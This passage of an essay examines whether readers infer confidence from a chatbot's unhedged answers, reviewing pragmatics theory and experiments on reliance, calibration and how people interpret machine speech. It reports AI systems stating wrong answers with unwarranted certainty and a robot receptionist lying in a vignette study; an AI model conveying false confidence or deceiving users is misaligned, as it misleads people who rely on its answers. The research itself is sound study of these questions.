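The other method is to consider whether the source writes like an expert. This works fairly well with people, because anyone who has learned to write like a physicist has usually picked up some physics. Chatbots learn the style directly, so they can write like physicists whether or not they are right. Plain statements are part of that style. Reference books rarely use "I think", and a system that learned to write like one would leave it out too, however strong or weak its evidence.

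Magnus is also sceptical about using a track record. A chatbot's accuracy depends on the topic and the wording of the question, and its developers may change the system at any time. These are good reasons to distrust an overall accuracy figure, but a recent record on similar questions would still help.

### Implicature when nobody intended it

Even if a chatbot can't assert anything, its plain answer might still carry an implicature of confidence. On Grice's account, it can do so only if several people's beliefs fit together. Connolly sets out the conditions, which look like this when the implied message is that the speaker is sure:

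1. The hearer presumes that the speaker is following the maxims.
2. To maintain that presumption, she has to suppose that he thinks he is sure.
3. He believes or knows that she can work this out.

The woman can draw the inference from a chatbot's statement as easily as from her colleague's. But the third condition requires the speaker to have a belief about her, and Connolly thinks nothing in how chatbots are built warrants describing them as having beliefs. If he is right, she has inferred something the chatbot didn't implicate.

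Connolly notices that the same reasoning applies to what people say to chatbots. He told a chatbot that he was delighted when a film's credits started rolling, and it replied as if he had given a negative opinion of the film. But on Grice's account, he can't have implicated that he disliked it, because the first two conditions now require the chatbot to presume and suppose things, which the reasoning assumes it can't do. Grice's conditions may be too strict if they rule out implicature in an exchange that went so smoothly.

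Connolly considers several solutions. Perhaps chatbots do something that works enough like believing, or perhaps the human does all the communicating and the rest is a fiction of the kind Mallory describes. Green and Michel's objectives might replace intentions, but Connolly points out that implicature requires a speaker to think about what the hearer will recognise, and Green and Michel developed their idea for cases that don't require this.

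A more radical solution is to drop the third condition. A text would then imply whatever a reasonable reader would work out by treating it as a cooperative contribution, whether or not anyone meant it. This would explain why a user can complain that an answer was misleading even if no one was trying to mislead her. But the inference has to be reasonable, and that depends on what the reader knows, or should know, about where the text came from. A visitor who hears the parrot from the next room may reasonably conclude that a guide is sure of the date. Once he sees the parrot, that conclusion is no longer reasonable, although the words are the same.

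The two accounts are closer when someone has designed the system to mark doubt. A railway departure board, for example, might show either "17:42" or "17:42 (estimated)". The board has no intentions, but its engineers decided when it should show the extra word and expected passengers to notice when it was missing. A passenger who sees a plain "17:42" can therefore infer that the time is firm, as the engineers intended. If a company trained its chatbot to say "I think" whenever its backing confidence was low, and expected users to rely on this, a plain answer could carry an implicature in much the same way, and the intention would be the company's.

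Without such a policy, the woman could still be right to infer confidence if the chatbot's wording happened to vary with its backing confidence. The missing hedge would then be a symptom of confidence, like a steady voice. If the wording doesn't vary, the answer may still imply confidence under the reader-based account, because a reader who assumes that chatbots hedge as people do may be making a reasonable mistake. How reasonable it is depends partly on how much she knows about chatbots and partly on whether she thinks of them as speakers.

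## Whether readers expect chatbots to talk as people do

It is partly a philosophical question whether the woman with the plaque should read "It opened in 1932" the same way from a chatbot as from a colleague. Experimenters can test whether people actually read the two alike by keeping the words the same and changing only the stated source.

Among people, who is speaking can make a big difference to how a remark is understood. A remark about being unable to sleep without a teddy bear sounds natural from a little girl but strange from a grown man. Wu and Cai (2026), in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, argue that listeners start from what they expect of the speaker's social group and refine those expectations as they get to know the individual. They encourage researchers to study AI systems as a new class of speaker. Someone new to a particular chatbot has to start from what she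 expects of computers in general, and those expectations seem to have changed.

### Whose right-hand side?

Suppose a speaker and a listener sit facing each other across a table with a stapler on each side. If the speaker says "Give me the stapler on the right," he could mean either one. A listener who picks the stapler on his own right assumes that the speaker was describing it from the listener's point of view, while a listener who picks the one on the speaker's right has adopted the speaker's point of view.

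In a 2011 experiment by Duran, Dale and Kreuz, listeners were more likely to take the speaker's viewpoint if they believed the speaker was a computer. Duran and colleagues concluded that people make more effort for a partner who seems less able to cooperate.

Ten years later, Loy and Demberg (2023) found the opposite effect in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*. They had people drag objects across a virtual table in response to spoken requests. In two experiments, with 274 and 220 people, some participants believed the requests came from another online worker and others believed they came from a computer program. In a third, with 284 people, everyone's partner was a computer that looked and sounded either modern or out of date. The results table shows how many people consistently took one viewpoint, their own or their partner's, when the two conflicted. The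 rest took a mix of both.

| Requests | Supposed partner | Took their own viewpoint | Took the speaker's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | Human | 81% | 13% |
| Left or right | Computer | 89% | 9% |
| Front or back | Human | 8% | 86% |
| Front or back | Computer | 31% | 64% |
| Both kinds | Old-fashioned computer | 38% | 22% |
| Both kinds | Modern computer | 60% | 13% |

Most people in the first experiment used their own left and right whoever was speaking, probably because swapping the two in one's head is hard. By this measure, the difference between human and computer partners narrowly missed statistical significance for left and right, but it was clear for front and back.

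Loy and Demberg think people now expect a capable computer to fit its words to the listener, so they leave that work to it. Feeling less obliged to make an effort for a machine wouldn't explain why people made more effort for the old-fashioned computer than for the modern one.

The partners' voices differed, although their words were the same. A woman recorded the human partner's requests, starting the first two with "Um, ok" or "Ok, now", while the computers had synthetic voices. Participants also found the old-fashioned computer slightly harder to understand. Loy and Demberg excluded many people who doubted that their partner or the interaction was genuine, including 175 of the 524 recruited for the first experiment. They collected all their data in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

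If people expect a capable machine to allow for where they are sitting, they may also expect it to indicate when its answers are uncertain. These abilities are quite different, though, because choosing the right word for a stapler requires keeping track of the listener's position, while hedging at the right times requires keeping track of how uncertain each answer is.

### The word that ChatGPT didn't send

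A puzzle about coloured shapes requires reasoning closer to that behind a missing hedge, because the listener has to consider what else the speaker could have said. In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) told 40 English speakers that ChatGPT had sent them one-word messages, each referring to one of three objects on the screen. ChatGPT could choose from only four messages, "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle".

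Suppose the screen shows a red square, a red circle and one object that isn't red, and ChatGPT sends the message "red". The literal meaning fits both red objects, but a listener who considers the alternatives should favour the square, because ChatGPT could have sent "circle" for the circle and could not send "square". The same reasoning applies in the Rational Speech Act example with the word "blue".

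Participants divided 100 points among the objects to show how likely they thought each one was. Someone who took "red" literally would give the square 50 points. The average was 60 when the message came from ChatGPT. In an earlier study with the same game, Mayn and Demberg told people that the messages came from an adult or a four-year-old child (*Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, 2024). The averages were 71 for the adult and 57 for the child. So messages from ChatGPT moved people about half as far from the literal reading as the same messages from an adult.

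People's explanations followed the same pattern. When asked why they placed their points as they did, 11 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group mentioned the clearer message it hadn't sent, compared with 17 of 40 for the adult and 6 of 40 for the child. Half of the ChatGPT group said they were guessing between the two red objects.

After the game, the experimenters explained the reasoning to the same participants and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT could do it. The average answer was 4.05 out of 5, and one participant called ChatGPT "a master at this". Yet most of those who gave the top rating had hardly favoured the square during the game.

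Mayn and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that some people may not have seen the trick until the questionnaire described it, and then assumed that ChatGPT would have seen it. That is plausible, but it applies equally to the people who thought they were playing with an adult, so it can't explain why the two groups differed. The second is that people believe ChatGPT *could* choose the most helpful word but don't count on it to. They may also see less point in working out what a program meant.

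The comparison with the adult is weaker than it looks because it combines two studies. Participants were not randomly assigned to an adult, a child or ChatGPT, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also had little experience with ChatGPT, rating their experience at about 2 out of 5 on average, and the instructions described version 3.5. People who now use chatbots every day might respond differently.

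The woman with the plaque could reason the same way about her chatbot's answer, because the chatbot could have said "I think 1932," just as ChatGPT could have said "circle." If people give less weight to what a chatbot leaves unsaid, they should also infer less confidence from a missing hedge, although a high opinion of the chatbot could offset this.

### Irony or mistake

People can also differ in how they explain an obviously false remark. If someone says he has eaten fried chicken all day and a friend replies, "You eat so healthily!", he will usually assume that she broke the maxim of quality on purpose to be ironic, rather than that she misheard.

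Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested whether people extend this assumption to machines. They showed 59 native Mandarin speakers short exchanges like this one. Thirty believed both parties were human, and 29 believed the replies came from an AI companion developed in a laboratory. In half of the main exchanges, the same reply made literal sense because the first speaker had eaten salad.

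Afterwards, participants reviewed the exchanges and explained any reply whose literal meaning didn't fit. On average, participants in the human group attributed about 28 replies to irony and 6 to misunderstanding. In the AI group, the averages were about 22 and 16. Irony was still the most common explanation for the AI's replies, but participants were much more likely to think it had misunderstood. Both groups were about equally likely to call an ironic reply sarcastic rather than humorous.

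Rao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps as they first read each reply. Ironic replies produced a more positive voltage than literal ones, and the size of this difference depended on the supposed speaker:

| Time after the key word appeared | Difference for human replies | Difference for AI replies |
|---|---|---|
| 150–300 milliseconds | 0.50 microvolts | 0.21 microvolts |
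| 450–900 milliseconds | 0.62 microvolts | 0.35 microvolts |

The two groups didn't differ significantly between 300 and 450 milliseconds. Researchers associate the later response with the effort of reinterpreting a sentence that doesn't make sense at face value. Rao and colleagues therefore interpret the weaker response as a sign that people made less effort to find an intended meaning in the AI's words.

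The recordings are hard to interpret, however. Within the AI group, people who considered AI more trustworthy showed an even smaller late response to irony, which Rao and colleagues take to mean that trust made the irony easier to understand. So they interpret a weak response as a sign that people didn't attribute an intention to the speaker when comparing the groups, but as a sign that people found the intention easily when comparing individuals. Both interpretations could be right, but the recordings alone can't establish either. Participants' statements about the replies are more useful evidence.

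That evidence has limits too. Rao and colleagues didn't preregister the study, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to an analysis plan in advance. They wrote all the exchanges themselves, and some replies may have seemed unnatural. They suggest that participants might have blamed this on the AI misunderstanding, but been too polite to say that a person had misunderstood. They also didn't ask how familiar participants were with AI, and the phrase "developed in a laboratory" may have suggested something cruder than a commercial chatbot.

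A reader who blames an odd reply on a misunderstanding is still treating the AI as sincere. She assumes that it "meant" its praise of the diet but had the facts wrong. If she took the same attitude to a date, she would accept that the chatbot was sincerely giving 1932 as its answer, but she would doubt its competence more than a colleague's and allow more readily for a mistake.

Rao and colleagues describe earlier recordings that suggest the same thing. Readers who believed that a language model had written a text reacted less strongly to words that didn't make sense but more strongly to grammatical errors, as if they expected the model to be unreliable about facts and perfect at grammar. When a model plainly states a wrong date, there is no grammatical error to alert them.

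### Filling in a short alert

People may be more willing to reason about a machine's words if they are working with it. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four imaginary delivery drones with the help of a spoken assistant. The screen showed 24 constantly changing numbers, such as each drone's battery level and altitude, and participants had to click on any that became critical. Before each 17-second scene, a briefing described some of the problems to come.

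For about half the participants, the assistant announced every problem in full, for instance "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of time. For the others, it kept track of what the briefing had covered. If they already had reason to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, it might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to warn them of another problem.

These short alerts worked well. By the end of a scene, participants had clicked on a problem the alert could refer to in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for alerts that named the drone. Their first click after a short alert was correct 92.7% of the time, although the words alone would have led them to a correct number only 29% of the time. People using this assistant caught 85.8% of problems overall, compared with 78.5% for those who heard only full alerts.

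People had to fill in what a short alert left out, and they took about 0.6 seconds longer to find the problem after it finished than after a full alert. But short alerts took over a second less to say, so people still found the problem about half a second sooner. One participant complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down".

Reasoning about the assistant explains only part of the high success rate. Participants who heard "battery low" could find the critical number by checking four battery readings instead of all 24 numbers. If two batteries were low, clicking on either counted as a success. Still, people were more likely to click first on a number they had already expected to become critical, even after Das and colleagues controlled for its value on the screen. So they were also using what they knew from the briefing.

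This seems to conflict with people's half-hearted reasoning about ChatGPT's one-word messages. Das and colleagues point to how each study introduced the machine. In their story, Mission Control gave the participant and the assistant the same briefing, so the two were partners with a shared task. The shape puzzle offered only messages that ChatGPT had supposedly produced earlier. This explanation is reasonable but untested, because the two tasks differ in many other ways. Also, no participant in the drone study heard the same alerts from a person, so people might have done even better with a human assistant.

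Participants who heard short alerts didn't rate their assistant as clearly more competent or trustworthy than the others rated theirs. People don't seem to need an unusually high opinion of a machine to infer what it leaves unsaid.

### Holding a machine to a speaker's standards

People may interpret a machine's words as they would a person's without holding the machine to the same rules. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, examined whether they apply the same rules, using a story about a hotel receptionist named Ken. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, but he says that she isn't in the hotel. Some of the 333 American participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions.

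When the manager really was in her office, 92% of participants said Ken had lied, whether he was a man or a robot. In another version, she had just gone out without Ken knowing, so what he said was accidentally true. There, 75% said the man had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People were less willing to say the robot intended to deceive the guest in this version, but roughly three-quarters still did. They blamed the robot about as much as the man.

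Ordinary people readily apply the concept of lying to a machine. This result counts against the view that readers treat machine speech as noise. Those who think a chatbot can't assert anything because nobody can sanction it could still reply that these people were wrong to blame the robot.

But Kneer's story stated what Ken knew and thought, so participants didn't have to decide whether a machine could have beliefs. The woman with the plaque gets no such description of her chatbot. Kneer does cite related experiments in which people could say that an AI system had only "knowledge" in scare quotes, but most preferred to say that it really knew.

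Lying is also a different fault from guessing. Ken says something he believes is false, whereas a chatbot that states a guess without a hedge may be giving its best answer. Carlos, who named a departure gate on a hunch, is a closer comparison. Most people objected to his statement even though they agreed that he believed it.

Broader research on robot deception is slightly more relevant to false confidence. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes an experiment in which 498 people each read one of three stories. In one, a robot lied about something other than itself. In another, it concealed a capacity or internal state, and in the last it seemed to have one it lacked. Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024) reports that 58% thought the lie about something else was justified, but that people on average disapproved of the two deceptions about the robot itself.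 They considered concealment the most deceptive.

A chatbot that states a guess flatly may likewise seem to have an internal state it lacks, in this case confidence. The experiment doesn't show that users would condemn the chatbot as they condemned the robot, since it didn't test unhedged guesses, and many people might not see a missing "I think" as deception.

Kneer now leads a European project, *Norms in language-based Human-AI Interaction*, that addresses this question more directly. According to the University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)*, the researchers plan to study what people in several cultures expect of AI systems in conversation and how they react when a system violates those expectations. They will also examine whether these expectations and reactions depend on the stakes and on the system's role and complexity. In August 2026, the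 *NIHAI* page of HERA, a humanities funding programme, listed the project's comparisons of assertion norms for chatbots and people as still in preparation.

The project's published results suggest that the norms for AI systems and people might differ. In a 2025 paper by Kneer and Viehoff on difficult trade-offs, participants wanted fairness to come before the greatest overall benefit more often when an AI system was deciding than when a person was. Kneer, Loi and Christen compared people's trust in an AI system with their trust in an equally able human expert, and found that how well people calibrated their trust varied by field.

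Researchers could compare the norms of assertion for people and chatbots by retelling the airport story with a chatbot in place of Carlos. In one version the chatbot would have read the departures monitor, and in the other it would have picked the most likely gate. If people rejected the unsupported statement as firmly as they did when Carlos made it, they would be holding the chatbot to a similar standard.

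Even that result wouldn't show that people infer confidence from a chatbot's plain answers, because they can believe that it *ought* to flag its guesses and also believe that it doesn't. Drivers agree that everyone should signal before turning, but a careful driver doesn't assume that a car that isn't signaling will go straight. The woman with the plaque can infer something from the missing hedge only if she expects her chatbot to follow the rule.

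### From short messages to missing hedges

None of the experiments on viewpoints, ambiguous messages, irony or alerts tested what people infer when a machine leaves out a hedge. Participants had to work out which object or problem the machine was referring to, or whether its remark was ironic, but nobody asked them how sure the machine seemed.

The experiments suggest that people don't interpret all machines in the same way. Thinking that a machine is capable can lead people to expect its words to suit them, as it did with the modern computer at the table. But the people who rated ChatGPT highly inferred little from its choice of words, while the drone monitors relied on an assistant they didn't consider especially competent. Whether people see the machine as working with them seems to matter at least as much as how capable they think it is.

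An ordinary conversation with a chatbot resembles the drone task in that the chatbot answers the user's own question at once and addresses her directly. Mayn and colleagues thought people might read ChatGPT's messages less literally under such conditions. So the woman with the plaque may read her chatbot's statements more as she would a colleague's than the shape puzzle would suggest. But she and the chatbot have no shared briefing, and she may not have told it that she is ordering a plaque.

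Inferring confidence from a missing hedge also differs from filling in a missing drone number. When the assistant said "battery low" without saying which drone it meant, listeners supplied the number themselves. A reader who treated a missing hedge the same way would supply the doubt instead of inferring confidence. She would take "It opened in 1932" to mean "It probably opened in 1932" because she knows that chatbots often guess. Skill at filling in what a machine leaves out could therefore lead readers either to infer confidence or to avoid inferring it, depending on what they believe about the machine.

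The shape puzzle also matters to the dispute over where implied confidence comes from. On the quantity argument, readers infer confidence by considering why the speaker didn't add "I think". If that is right, people who are less inclined to think about a machine's alternatives should infer less confidence from its plain statements. But if a declarative sentence signals knowledge by default, readers can recognize the signal without considering the alternatives, so a reluctance to reason about ChatGPT's choice of words would make little difference.

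An experimenter could begin to separate these explanations by showing people the same plain sentence from a colleague and from a chatbot and asking how sure each speaker is. A lower rating for the chatbot would fit the quantity argument, but it might only mean that people thought the chatbot knew less. Equal ratings would fit the default explanation, but they could also occur if people expected fewer hedges from the chatbot but thought it was better informed, and the two effects canceled out. To rule this out, the experimenter would also have to vary what participants knew about when each speaker hedges.

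## How much confidence readers take from plain chatbot answers

Most experiments on plain chatbot answers don't measure implied confidence directly. Some measure reliance, meaning whether participants act on an answer without checking it or replacing it with their own. In others, participants rate how likely the answer is to be right. In a few, they rate how sure a machine seems, but the machine in the most thorough of these doesn't use words.

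### Judging an answer by its opening words

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) came close to isolating the effect of the hedge by hiding the answer. The study asked 25 people in the United States to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. The questions were about capital cities that few people know, such as Palau's. Participants each saw 106 replies, cut off before the answer (for instance, "I think it's..."), and chose each time whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

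| Opening of Marvin's reply | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| Marked as sure (average) | 89.4% |
| Plain (average) | 86.3% |
| Hedged (average) | 9.5% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

People relied on plain openings almost as often as on those that expressed certainty, and about nine times as often as on hedged ones. But most of the hedges that Zhou and colleagues tested were blunt admissions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The milder "I think" reduced reliance less, and 11 of the 25 people still relied on an answer that used it.

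Participants never saw the answers, so the answers' merits can't explain the result. Length can't either, because the hedged openings were mostly longer than the plain ones, and other research has found that length makes an answer more convincing. Marvin was an AI agent throughout, so trust in machines doesn't explain the differences between openings, but it could explain part of the 86%. Without a human Marvin for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of that figure comes from the plain wording and how much from a general willingness to rely on AI.

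Zhou and colleagues conclude that people take the absence of any marker as a sign of certainty. That goes a little further than their data, because participants could only choose whether or not to rely on an answer. Someone who thought a plain answer was 75% likely to be right and a "sure" answer 95% likely might rely on both. The 3-point difference in reliance therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of answer seemed equally confident.

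Participants saw both plain and hedged wording, as in the rain and party experiments, so they had more reason to infer something from a missing hedge than a user whose chatbot rarely hedges.

The phrases in the experiment came from nine language models, including GPT-4, Claude-2 and LLaMA-2, which Zhou and colleagues queried between June and November 2023. When exam questions came without a request to express confidence, the models included a level of confidence in at most about 5% of answers. When the prompt did request it, 47% of the answers marked as sure were wrong.

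Zhou and colleagues trace part of this reluctance to hedge to the people who rate answers during training. In several datasets of such ratings, people preferred hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones. A model trained to predict human ratings showed a much stronger bias, scoring plain openings at 4.03 on average and hedged ones at −1.86. (Openings marked as sure scored 0.82, so it favoured plain wording over explicit certainty too.)

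### What happens after false confidence

To see how people respond when Marvin's wording misleads them, Zhou and colleagues recruited three more groups of 25 people for a 50-round version of the game. Participants now saw his full answers and learned their result after each round. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half of his answers were wrong, so always relying on him would earn zero points overall.

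For the first group, Marvin always sounded sure when he was right and always hedged when he was wrong. Within about 20 rounds, people had learned to rely on nearly all of his confident answers and hardly any of his hedged ones. They made the right choice 97% of the time overall.

For the second group, Marvin sounded sure about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and people relied on these 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds, his wording always showed whether he was right, but participants made the right choice only 86% of the time. They had also become slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. For the third group, Marvin instead hedged five right answers early on. This group did worse at first, choosing correctly 66% of the time compared with the second group's 76%, but reached 98% once his wording became reliable.

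A few confidently stated errors did more lasting damage than a few needless hedges. But the groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying. That may also have removed some of the people Marvin misled most.

These later games are weaker evidence about missing hedges than the first experiment, because Marvin explicitly told people "I'm sure" and turned out to be wrong. A chatbot that gives a wrong date without a hedge hasn't claimed to be certain, so its users might be more forgiving.

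Misleading confidence scores seem to cause similar problems. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people work on logic puzzles with an AI system that displayed a confidence score with each recommendation. Well-calibrated scores improved people's accuracy by 20%, and miscalibrated ones by only about 2%. People were more likely to accept wrong recommendations that came with a high score. As in the Marvin games, participants saw a signal of confidence on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show what people infer when there isn't one.

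How often people rely on explicitly certain answers also varies. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), which included GPT-4o among its models, people relied on answers marked as sure about 65% of the time on average across languages, well below the 89% in the Marvin experiment. The 86% for plain openings may not hold in other settings either.

### Accepting the wrong puzzle piece

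A more recent experiment separates how sure a machine seems from whether people think it is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person, the Helper, could see a target pattern and told an AI Worker which pieces to place. The Helper couldn't see the Worker's pieces or what it did with them, so an instruction such as "Place the pink spiral piece at the top left" could fit two pieces without the Helper knowing.

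Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people some of these exchanges from the Helper's position. Participants rated how likely the Worker was to have chosen the right piece and how confident it seemed, and they said how they would respond. Some saw the Worker's original message, which was often vague and sometimes just repeated the Helper's description. Others saw the same message with a precise description of the piece added, or with that description and a hedge. The researchers added the hedge only when the Worker had chosen the wrong piece.

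People who saw the original messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves, and their ratings showed that they could tell right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. When the messages included descriptions and hedges, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones. Poelitz and colleagues report that hedging also affected how confident the Worker seemed.

This design has an advantage over the Marvin experiment because each participant saw only one kind of message. Those who read the originals had no hedged versions to compare them with, yet they still accepted most of the wrong moves. Apparently, the Worker's failure to mention its doubts was enough for participants to accept mistakes, even when nothing drew attention to the omission.

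But the drop from 78% to 36% reflects two changes to the message. A Helper who reads that the Worker has placed a blue spiral can spot a mistake without any hedge, simply because she wanted a pink one. The better comparison is between described messages with and without the hedge, which were almost the same length, averaging 37.7 and 36.4 words. Poelitz and colleagues say that hedges helped especially, though they also placed them with a precision that no real system could match. (How well hedges work when the system has to decide where to put them is a separate question.)

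Accepting a move also doesn't show that participants thought the Worker was certain, since some may have had doubts but thought it wasn't worth interrupting the game. The original message also left out details they needed to check the move, so part of the 78% may reflect a lack of information rather than trust in the Worker.

Alongside the human study, Poelitz and colleagues tested three newer models in the Worker's role. GPT-4.1 responded with a clarification request to 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 to 16.7%, with GPT-5.5 between them. Newer models may therefore still give readers few signs of doubt, at least in this task.

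### What the model knows and what its readers think it knows

If a chatbot's wording conveyed the confidence behind its answers well, readers would trust those answers more when they were more likely to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how far ordinary explanations fall short of this. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini for short-answer trivia questions.

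For the exam questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For the trivia, they showed GPT-4o mini its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Then 122 people in the United States read the models' answers with their default explanations. A typical explanation began "The answer is [A] Velocity" and then gave reasons. Each person saw 40 answers from one model and estimated how likely each was to be right, without seeing the model's confidence.

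Steyvers and colleagues compared people's estimates with the models' confidence in two ways. The first, expected calibration error, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by how much confidence each one received, then calculate:

ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *N*) × |conf(*B*) − acc(*B*)|

Here *B* is one bin, |*B*| is the number of answers in it and *N* is the total number of answers. The average confidence in the bin is conf(*B*), and acc(*B*) is the proportion of its answers that are right. Suppose a reader gives half of the answers a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 60% chance. If 70% of the first half and 50% of the second half are right, her confidence is too high by 0.20 and 0.10, and her calibration error is 0.15, where zero is perfect calibration.

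The second measure is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Someone can be badly calibrated but discriminate well, for example by rating every right answer at 99% and every wrong one at 90%.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the models had been told to word as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each step up in expressed certainty made people think the answer was more likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched, such as those for "not sure" explanations of low-confidence answers.

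| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

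With the default wording, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right, but the default wording didn't convey it to readers. Matching the wording to the model's confidence gave readers some of that information.

The calibration results are less uniform. When readers misjudged the models on the exam questions, they mostly overestimated how often the models were right. For GPT-4o mini, which was somewhat underconfident, readers' calibration error was only slightly higher than the model's own.

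The choice of questions may also have exaggerated how much people overestimated the models. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered about 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who knew how good it usually was at trivia would have expected too much of it here, however its answers were worded. But this can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM2 was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and its readers had the largest calibration error.

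The benefit of matched wording is also uncertain. No participant used a system whose wording tracked its confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best results on the same data. When they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, a little over half the improvement remained.

### Other reasons to believe an explanation

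Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely an answer was to be right, which isn't the same as how sure the model seemed. A reader's estimate could also depend on the explanation's length, how convincing she found its reasons, and what she already knew about the subject.

In the second experiment, people gave higher estimates to longer explanations across the three models, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. The typical GPT-3.5 explanation was 115 words in the long version, 34 in the short version and 9 in a version that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Default explanations also gave reasons at some length, so part of people's confidence in them probably did not come from the absence of a hedge.

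Readers' own knowledge seems to have mattered less. When they could give their own answers to the exam questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't measurably better at judging the model's answers on it. Matched wording helped readers recognise doubtful answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to come up with better ones. The woman ordering the plaque can do better because she can look up the date.

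The reasons in an explanation are harder to separate from the hedge. Steyvers and colleagues produced "not sure" explanations by prompting the model to explain *why* it was unsure, so readers saw arguments against the answer as well as a hedge. One GPT-3.5 explanation expressed uncertainty about answer A at the start and gave D as the correct answer at the end.

A third experiment, with 81 people, addressed part of this problem. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrite their own default explanations as if they were not sure, somewhat sure or very sure. Because each version started from the same explanation, the reasoning should have changed less. Matching the rewritten explanations to the models' confidence again improved both measures. For PaLM2, discrimination rose from 0.602 to 0.689.

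So wording does affect how much people believe an answer, even when the answer includes reasons. But Steyvers and colleagues never compared a plain explanation with the same explanation with "I think" added, so their results show only what default explanations as a whole lead people to believe. The first Marvin experiment shows the effect of a hedge more directly. All three models in the Steyvers study also date from 2024 or earlier, and daily chatbot users may have become more or less sceptical since then.

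### Machines that seem sure without saying anything

Readers may also expect a machine to be confident before they read its answer. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested this in seven preregistered experiments, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In most of them, participants watched a person and an AI agent make a series of choices and rated how confident each seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The accuracy and response times shown for the person and the AI came from the same source, so neither performed better overall.

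The table gives the average ratings in the five experiments that compared the confidence of people and machines. In the first three, the agent had to say which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern.

| Experiment | Participants | Task and description of the AI | AI's confidence | Person's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Striped pattern, robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
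| 2 | 109 | Striped pattern, robot, with both agents responding at machine-like speed | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 56 | Striped pattern, computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 59 | Country populations, computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6 | 60 | Emotions in faces, computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to a factual question such as a bridge's opening date. Colombatto and Fleming first had ten people answer 176 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Each observer then saw one person's 176 choices at the speed they were originally made. The observer believed that half of the choices came from another participant and half from a computer algorithm trained for the task, but all of them came from the same person, and the experimenters had divided them at random.

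Observers rated the supposed algorithm as about 4 points more confident, and also as more competent and more trustworthy. The difference in confidence was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.036) and less than half the size of the differences in the visual experiments. On factual questions, then, knowing that an answer comes from a machine may not add much to how confident it seems.

On the emotion task, ratings of the AI and the person did not differ overall, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be especially good at reading faces. Participants gave higher ratings to whichever they saw second. Some said the human choices surprised them, so seeing a person make odd judgements first may have made the AI look better.

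Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people infer a machine's confidence from how accurate they expect it to be. To test this, their seventh experiment had 57 people watch two algorithms look for the striped pattern and see whether each choice was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Participants then watched both make more choices, this time without learning which were right, and rated how confident each algorithm seemed. Both were now right 65% of the time, but people rated the previously better one's confidence at 58.9 and the other's at 55.1.

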